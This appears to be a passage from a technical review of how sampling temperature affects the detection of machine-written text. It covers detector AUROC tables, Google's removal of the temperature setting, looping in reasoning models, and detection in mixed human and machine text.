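TempTest and the signed change rank the texts in the same order. Like Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, both rate everything up to T = 1.5 as more machine-like than the human text and fail at T = 2. The absolute change corrects the error at T = 2, but it rates pure sampling and T = 1.5 as more human-like than the human text, two cases the signed change ranked correctly. This happens because taking the absolute value reverses the order of the human and machine averages whenever both are negative, whether or not that order was correct.

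The result on real text depends on the average change for human writing. If that average is close to 0, as Ma and colleagues found with Falcon-7B, using the absolute value works like the second threshold that Dubois and colleagues suggested for Binoculars. Neither method helps at the temperature where the machine average crosses the human one.

GEN provides a direct test because the probability Falcon-7B assigns to text varies widely across its eight generators. Tang and colleagues report these AUROCs.

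| Generator | Log-probability | TempTest | NTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Falcon-7B assigned almost all the text by GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, a lower probability than the human text. TempTest therefore ranked the two almost perfectly in the wrong order, while NTS recovered most of the signal. Reversing TempTest's rule would have given 0.94 for GPT-OSS 20B but 0.10 for GPT-OSS 120B, whereas NTS handled both without anyone having to choose a direction. In the middle of the table, where the reversal is only partial, taking the absolute value brought detection to about chance for three generators,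 which is better than a wrong ranking but no use to someone checking a text.

High temperature is only one possible reason that machine text, such as the GPT-OSS 20B text, looks improbable. Improbable text may also explain the lead of NTS on RAID, which includes text generated with a repetition penalty that one-sided detectors rated as human. The closest test of high temperature itself by Ma and colleagues used RAID texts that a paraphrasing program had rewritten at high temperature. The AUROC of NTS fell from 0.856 to 0.800, with Fast-DetectGPT at 0.772 and Binoculars at 0.762. They list this loss among the limitations of their method, which suggests that using the absolute value did not fully protect it against unusually surprising text.

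## Temperature in current assistant and reasoning models

TempTest and NTS rely on the traces that a chosen temperature leaves in text, and Kempton and colleagues worried that people might stop choosing one. Users of Google's newest models can no longer set the temperature. Where users can still set it, it probably affects an assistant less than it affected the raw models in many of the experiments above, because an assistant's training already narrows its choice of words.

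### What Google lets users set

Google first advised against changing the temperature and then removed the option. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends the default of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematical or reasoning tasks. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* gives the same warning. For the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, the sample code in Google's *Content generation parameters* sets the temperature to 0.

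Google deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k on July 21, 2026, according to a changelog kept by Tech Dev Notes (2026). Google explains in its developer documentation that Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore all three settings, and that later generations will return an error. Frequency and presence penalties already cause an error in 3.6 Flash, according to Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*. Developers who want more consistent answers can instead write explicit rules into the system instruction, the standing directions they give a model.

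The notice covers all future Gemini releases, so a request that sets a temperature for Gemini 4 should fail, although the notice doesn't name that model. The advice to stay at 1.0 no longer matters for these releases. The notice doesn't give the temperature they use.

Gemini 2.5 is still available, but Tech Dev Notes' *gemini docs* records that in September 2026 Google limited it to people who had already used it. Google directs new projects to 3.5 Flash-Lite or 3.8 Flash, and the new rule applies to both.

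A model that silently ignores a setting can mislead researchers. If a researcher requests one set of texts from Gemini 3.6 Flash at T = 0.3 and another at T = 0.9, the model will write both at the same temperature. A detector will score about equally on both sets, and the researcher may conclude that the detector is robust to temperature. The Hugging Face default of top-k 50 misled researchers in a similar way.

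Researchers have set temperatures for other companies' models. The main tests in *Learn-to-Distance* used OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku at T = 0.8, and a study of mixed human and machine text varied the temperature of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku date from 2024, so the *Learn-to-Distance* tests don't show which temperature settings OpenAI and Anthropic allow for their late-2026 models.

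### Why T = 1 gives an assistant less variety

Companies commonly turn a raw text-prediction model into an assistant by training it further on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would choose, and reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant to produce answers with high predicted ratings. Reasoning models often get a further round of training in which the reward depends on whether the answer is correct.

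A penalty usually keeps the assistant from moving too far from the raw model. If p(x) is the raw model's probability for a text x, r(x) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible result of this training is

q(x) = p(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The smaller the penalty, the more probability moves to the highest-rated texts. With no penalty at all, the best strategy is to give the top-rated answer every time. If people simply preferred probable texts, so that r(x) was proportional to ln p(x), the formula would raise p(x) to a power above 1. That is the same as applying a temperature below 1 to the whole text.

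In the whale example, suppose "beach" has a reward of 1, the other four words have a reward of 0, and β is 0.5. Training multiplies the odds of "beach" by exp(2), or 7.4, which raises its probability from 0.50 to 0.88. The table compares the two models at three temperatures. The last column is the average surprisal under the raw model, the kind that zero-shot detectors often use for scoring.

| Model | Temperature | Probability of "beach" | Average surprisal (nats) |
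|---|---|---|---|
| Raw model | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Raw model | 1 | 0.50 | 1.33 |
| Raw model | 2 | 0.34 | 1.61 |
| Assistant | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Assistant | 1 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Assistant | 2 | 0.58 | 1.27 |

The assistant at T = 1 is more predictable than the raw model at T = 0.5. Temperature also affects the assistant less in the usual range. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 reduces average surprisal by 0.15 nats for the assistant and 0.37 for the raw model.

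No single temperature undoes this training. At T = 3.2 the assistant would choose "beach" 2.5 times as often as "shore", as the raw model does. But "shore" would be only 1.5 times as likely as "ice", compared with 4 times in the raw model. Temperature changes the gaps between all the words, but the reward in this example changed only the gap between "beach" and the rest.

Measurements on real models are consistent with this. In RAID, switching from greedy decoding to pure sampling nearly halved the detectors' average accuracy on base models but lowered it by only four points on chat models. The comparison isn't exact because the two groups contained different models, with GPT-2 among the base models and Llama 2 among the chat models. Marchisio and colleagues found that Command R, an assistant model, had only one plausible next token in most steps.

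If newer assistants are less overconfident, as Kempton and colleagues suspect, temperature may matter more for their text than these older measurements suggest.

### Loops in reasoning models

Tests on other companies' models support Google's warning about loops. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open reasoning models the 60 problems from two years of AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They sampled 20 answers to each problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with no repetition penalty. They counted an answer as looping if it contained the same 30-gram at least 20 times, a much stricter rule than the one Holtzman and colleagues applied to GPT-2.

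Every reasoning model they tested looped at low temperatures. The table gives the share of looping answers at T = 0 for four models.

| Model | Answers with a loop at T = 0 |
|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers | 76% |
| Qwen 32B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers | 37% |
| OpenThinker3 1.5B, trained on QwQ-32B's answers | 30% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

Loops became rarer as the temperature rose and largely disappeared at the higher settings. Harder problems caused more loops. OpenThinker3 1.5B looped in 51% of its answers to the hardest third of the problems and 13% of those to the easiest third.

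Loops had become less of a problem in ordinary assistants. Some that Pipis and colleagues tested hardly looped at all, even when reasoning models from the same family looped often. Reasoning models learn from examples of backtracking, restating facts and trying again, and these habits can easily turn into loops. A round of reinforcement learning made little difference to looping in the only pair of models that allowed the comparison, two versions of Microsoft's Phi-4.

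OpenThinker3 1.5B, which was distilled from QwQ-32B, looped more than seven times as often as its teacher. A student model that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of looping. In one answer, OpenThinker3 1.5B got stuck repeating that a two-letter word is a sorted pair of letters. When QwQ-32B continued the answer from just before the loop, it made progress, even with greedy decoding.

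The researchers trained small models on an artificial puzzle to show how such errors cause loops. A path leads from a start point to a junction with five branches, only one of which leads to the goal. In the training examples, the walker takes the correct next step with probability 0.7 and returns to the start with probability 0.3. Returning to the start is easy to learn, but picking the right branch is hard. A model that can't tell the branches apart spreads the 0.7 evenly, giving each 0.14. Returning to the start, at 0.3, is then the most probable single choice at the junction.

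At T = 1 the model goes back 30% of the time. At T = 0.5 the probabilities are squared, giving 0.09 for going back and 0.0196 for each of the five branches, so after normalizing, the model goes back 48% of the time. With greedy decoding it always goes back and never reaches the goal. Raising the temperature gets the model out of the loop, but it still chooses among the branches at random. In the experiment, accuracy was 5% with greedy decoding and about 20%, the level of chance, at higher temperatures.

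The model was more accurate when its training examples also included wrong branches followed by a return to the start. At T = 1 it then reached the goal 72% of the time, but took 67.4 steps on average, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. Similarly, among the open reasoning models, the OpenThinker3 models still wrote longer answers than QwQ-32B at temperatures where loops had largely disappeared.

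Raising the temperature did solve the problem when the learning errors were small. In another version of the puzzle, the training examples chose all five branches equally often, which is easy to learn. The model still slightly favored one or two branches, and they were the same ones each time it returned to the junction. With greedy decoding, it kept revisiting them and reached the goal 44% of the time. At the positive temperatures tested, accuracy was about 99%, and at T = 1 the walks were about as short as in the training examples. Training on examples that preferred untried branches removed the loops even with greedy decoding.

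Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap when learning errors are large. They also found that each repetition makes the next one more likely, as already seen in GPT-2. Their puzzle is far simpler than real reasoning, and they caution that other causes probably contribute to loops in real models.

Their models did not include Gemini, so their results make Google's warning plausible but don't confirm it. In a post on Google's forum, *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, a developer reports endless reasoning loops in 3% to 5% of requests when sending more than 100 prompts at once. This is a single report, and the heavy load may have contributed.

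Such loops seldom help a detector, because they occur in the reasoning and a reader usually receives only the final answer. The forum post describes an exception, in which the model ran out of tokens while looping and the software returned the unfinished reasoning as the answer.

### Training at some temperatures and testing at others

*Learn-to-Distance*, published in January 2026, tests whether a trained detector still works when the temperature changes. Its detector asks Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, to rewrite a text four times. It then computes

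|ln p(x)/n − ln p(x′)/n′|

for each rewrite x′ and averages the results, where n and n′ are the numbers of tokens in the original and the rewrite. A small difference indicates machine text, on the reasoning that a model changes less when it rewrites text that a model wrote. The model that supplies p is also a version of Gemma, trained further to make the difference large for human text and small for machine text.

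The detector's AUROC hardly changed when its training and test texts came from different temperatures, all between 0.01 and 1.0.

The increase to T = 1 hurt the Llama-3.2-3B classifiers more, but Llama-3.2-3B had no training as an assistant, which may explain much of the difference. If an assistant has only one likely next token at most steps, its texts at T = 0.2 and T = 1.0 will be much alike, and a detector trained on either should recognize the other. The test doesn't show how much of the stability comes from the detector and how much from the assistant.

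Detection at a fixed temperature depended heavily on the prompt. In the main tests, assistants rewrote, polished or expanded human texts at T = 0.8. On GPT-4o's output, Binoculars had an average AUROC of 0.61 for rewritten texts and 0.77 for expanded ones. On Claude 3.5 Haiku's output, it averaged 0.66 across the three tasks, compared with 0.98 for the new detector. A temperature below 1 therefore doesn't guarantee that a zero-shot detector will work, especially when the machine text keeps much of a human draft.

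Apart from a few entries of exactly 0, none of the several hundred AUROCs that *Learn-to-Distance* reports for zero-shot scores is below 0.5. A score with no signal should fall below 0.5 about half the time, so the tables probably give each score in whichever direction worked better. If so, they would not show cases in which a detector rated human text as more machine-like than machine text.

### Mixed human and machine text

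*Detecting LLM-Generated Tokens in Human–LLM Coauthored Text* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding which parts of a document a model wrote. The method gives each token a score from AdaDetectGPT and averages it with its neighbors' scores, because single scores are too noisy. Averaging over a wider window reduces the noise but may mix human and machine text, so the method chooses the width separately at each position.

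For the temperature test, Lu and colleagues divided human stories, news articles and essays into four-sentence blocks. They kept between one and four sentences of each block and had the non-reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast write the rest at T = 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. The AUROC is the chance that a random machine token scores as more machine-like than a random human token in the same document. They report the median document's AUROC for each genre, and the table averages the three genres.

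| Method | T = 0.3 | T = 0.6 | T = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 0.852 | 0.857 | 0.857 |
| DeBERTa, a trained token classifier | 0.838 | 0.840 | 0.836 |
| TriBERT, a trained boundary detector | 0.757 | 0.756 | 0.760 |

The other three methods scored lower and were about as stable. The overall ranking of the six was the same at all three temperatures, but DeBERTa scored slightly higher than the new method on stories at T = 0.3 and on news at T = 0.6. The paper nonetheless describes the new method as the best on news at every temperature.

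The type of data mattered far more than temperature. Lu and colleagues also tested 1,445 documents that volunteers had written with suggestions from GPT-3, which they could accept, edit or reject. DeBERTa, trained on Yelp reviews that GPT-5 nano had continued, generalized to Grok's text at three temperatures, but its AUROC on the volunteers' documents was 0.491, no better than guessing. The new method's AUROC on these documents was 0.765.

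### Four presets in one training set

Like Dubois and colleagues, who used 37 sampling settings, Gromadzki, Wróblewska and Kaliska (2026) mixed settings in the training data for *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text*. They generated 1.9 billion tokens with 21 models and randomly assigned one of four presets to each batch of prompts.

| Temperature | Top-k | Top-p | Name of the preset |
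|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 1.0 | deterministic |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.95 | balanced |
| 0.7 | 50 | 0.9 | creative |
| 1.0 | 30 | 0.95 | highly creative |

Their best detector, an unchanged Phi-4 with a small trained layer on top, classified 99.6% of the tokens in the test set correctly. An existing public detector classified 88.0% of the texts correctly, though this figure counts texts rather than tokens, and the detector could read only the first 768 tokens of each text.

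The 99.6% is an average over all four presets, so it could hide a weakness at one of them. The training and test texts came from the same mixture, so the experiment doesn't test unfamiliar settings. Even the "highly creative" preset is restrictive, because it limits the choice to 30 tokens at each step, and GPT-2 text with a limit of 40 was already much more predictable than human writing.

Gromadzki and colleagues also cleaned up texts with long stretches of white space or repeated phrases, which they think weaker models produced at high temperatures. But repeated phrases are more typical of greedy decoding, so the cleaning may have removed some of the clearest signs of the "deterministic" preset.

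### What remains untested above T = 1

None of the three studies used a temperature above 1 or varied a repetition penalty. In the Llama-3.2-3B experiment, those two kinds of setting made Binoculars rank human and machine text in the wrong order. The three studies' stable results cover the range of settings where detectors had mostly worked before.

Above T = 1, the detector in *Learn-to-Distance* could mistake model text for human writing. Gemma would probably replace the odd words that a high temperature produces, so its rewrites would differ sharply from the original. The detector treats a large difference as a sign of human writing. Training on high-temperature text might prevent this, as it did for the classifiers of Dubois and colleagues.

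An assistant may need a higher temperature than a raw model before detectors fail. In the whale example, the assistant's text at T = 2 is still slightly more predictable than pure samples from the raw model. But that example has only five words, and an assistant with a full vocabulary has a long tail of improbable tokens, which high temperatures make more likely. The three studies don't show at what temperature detectors would start to fail on assistant text, or whether they would fail as suddenly as they did between T = 0.9 and T = 1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B. This matters most for open models, because anyone who runs one can set its temperature freely.
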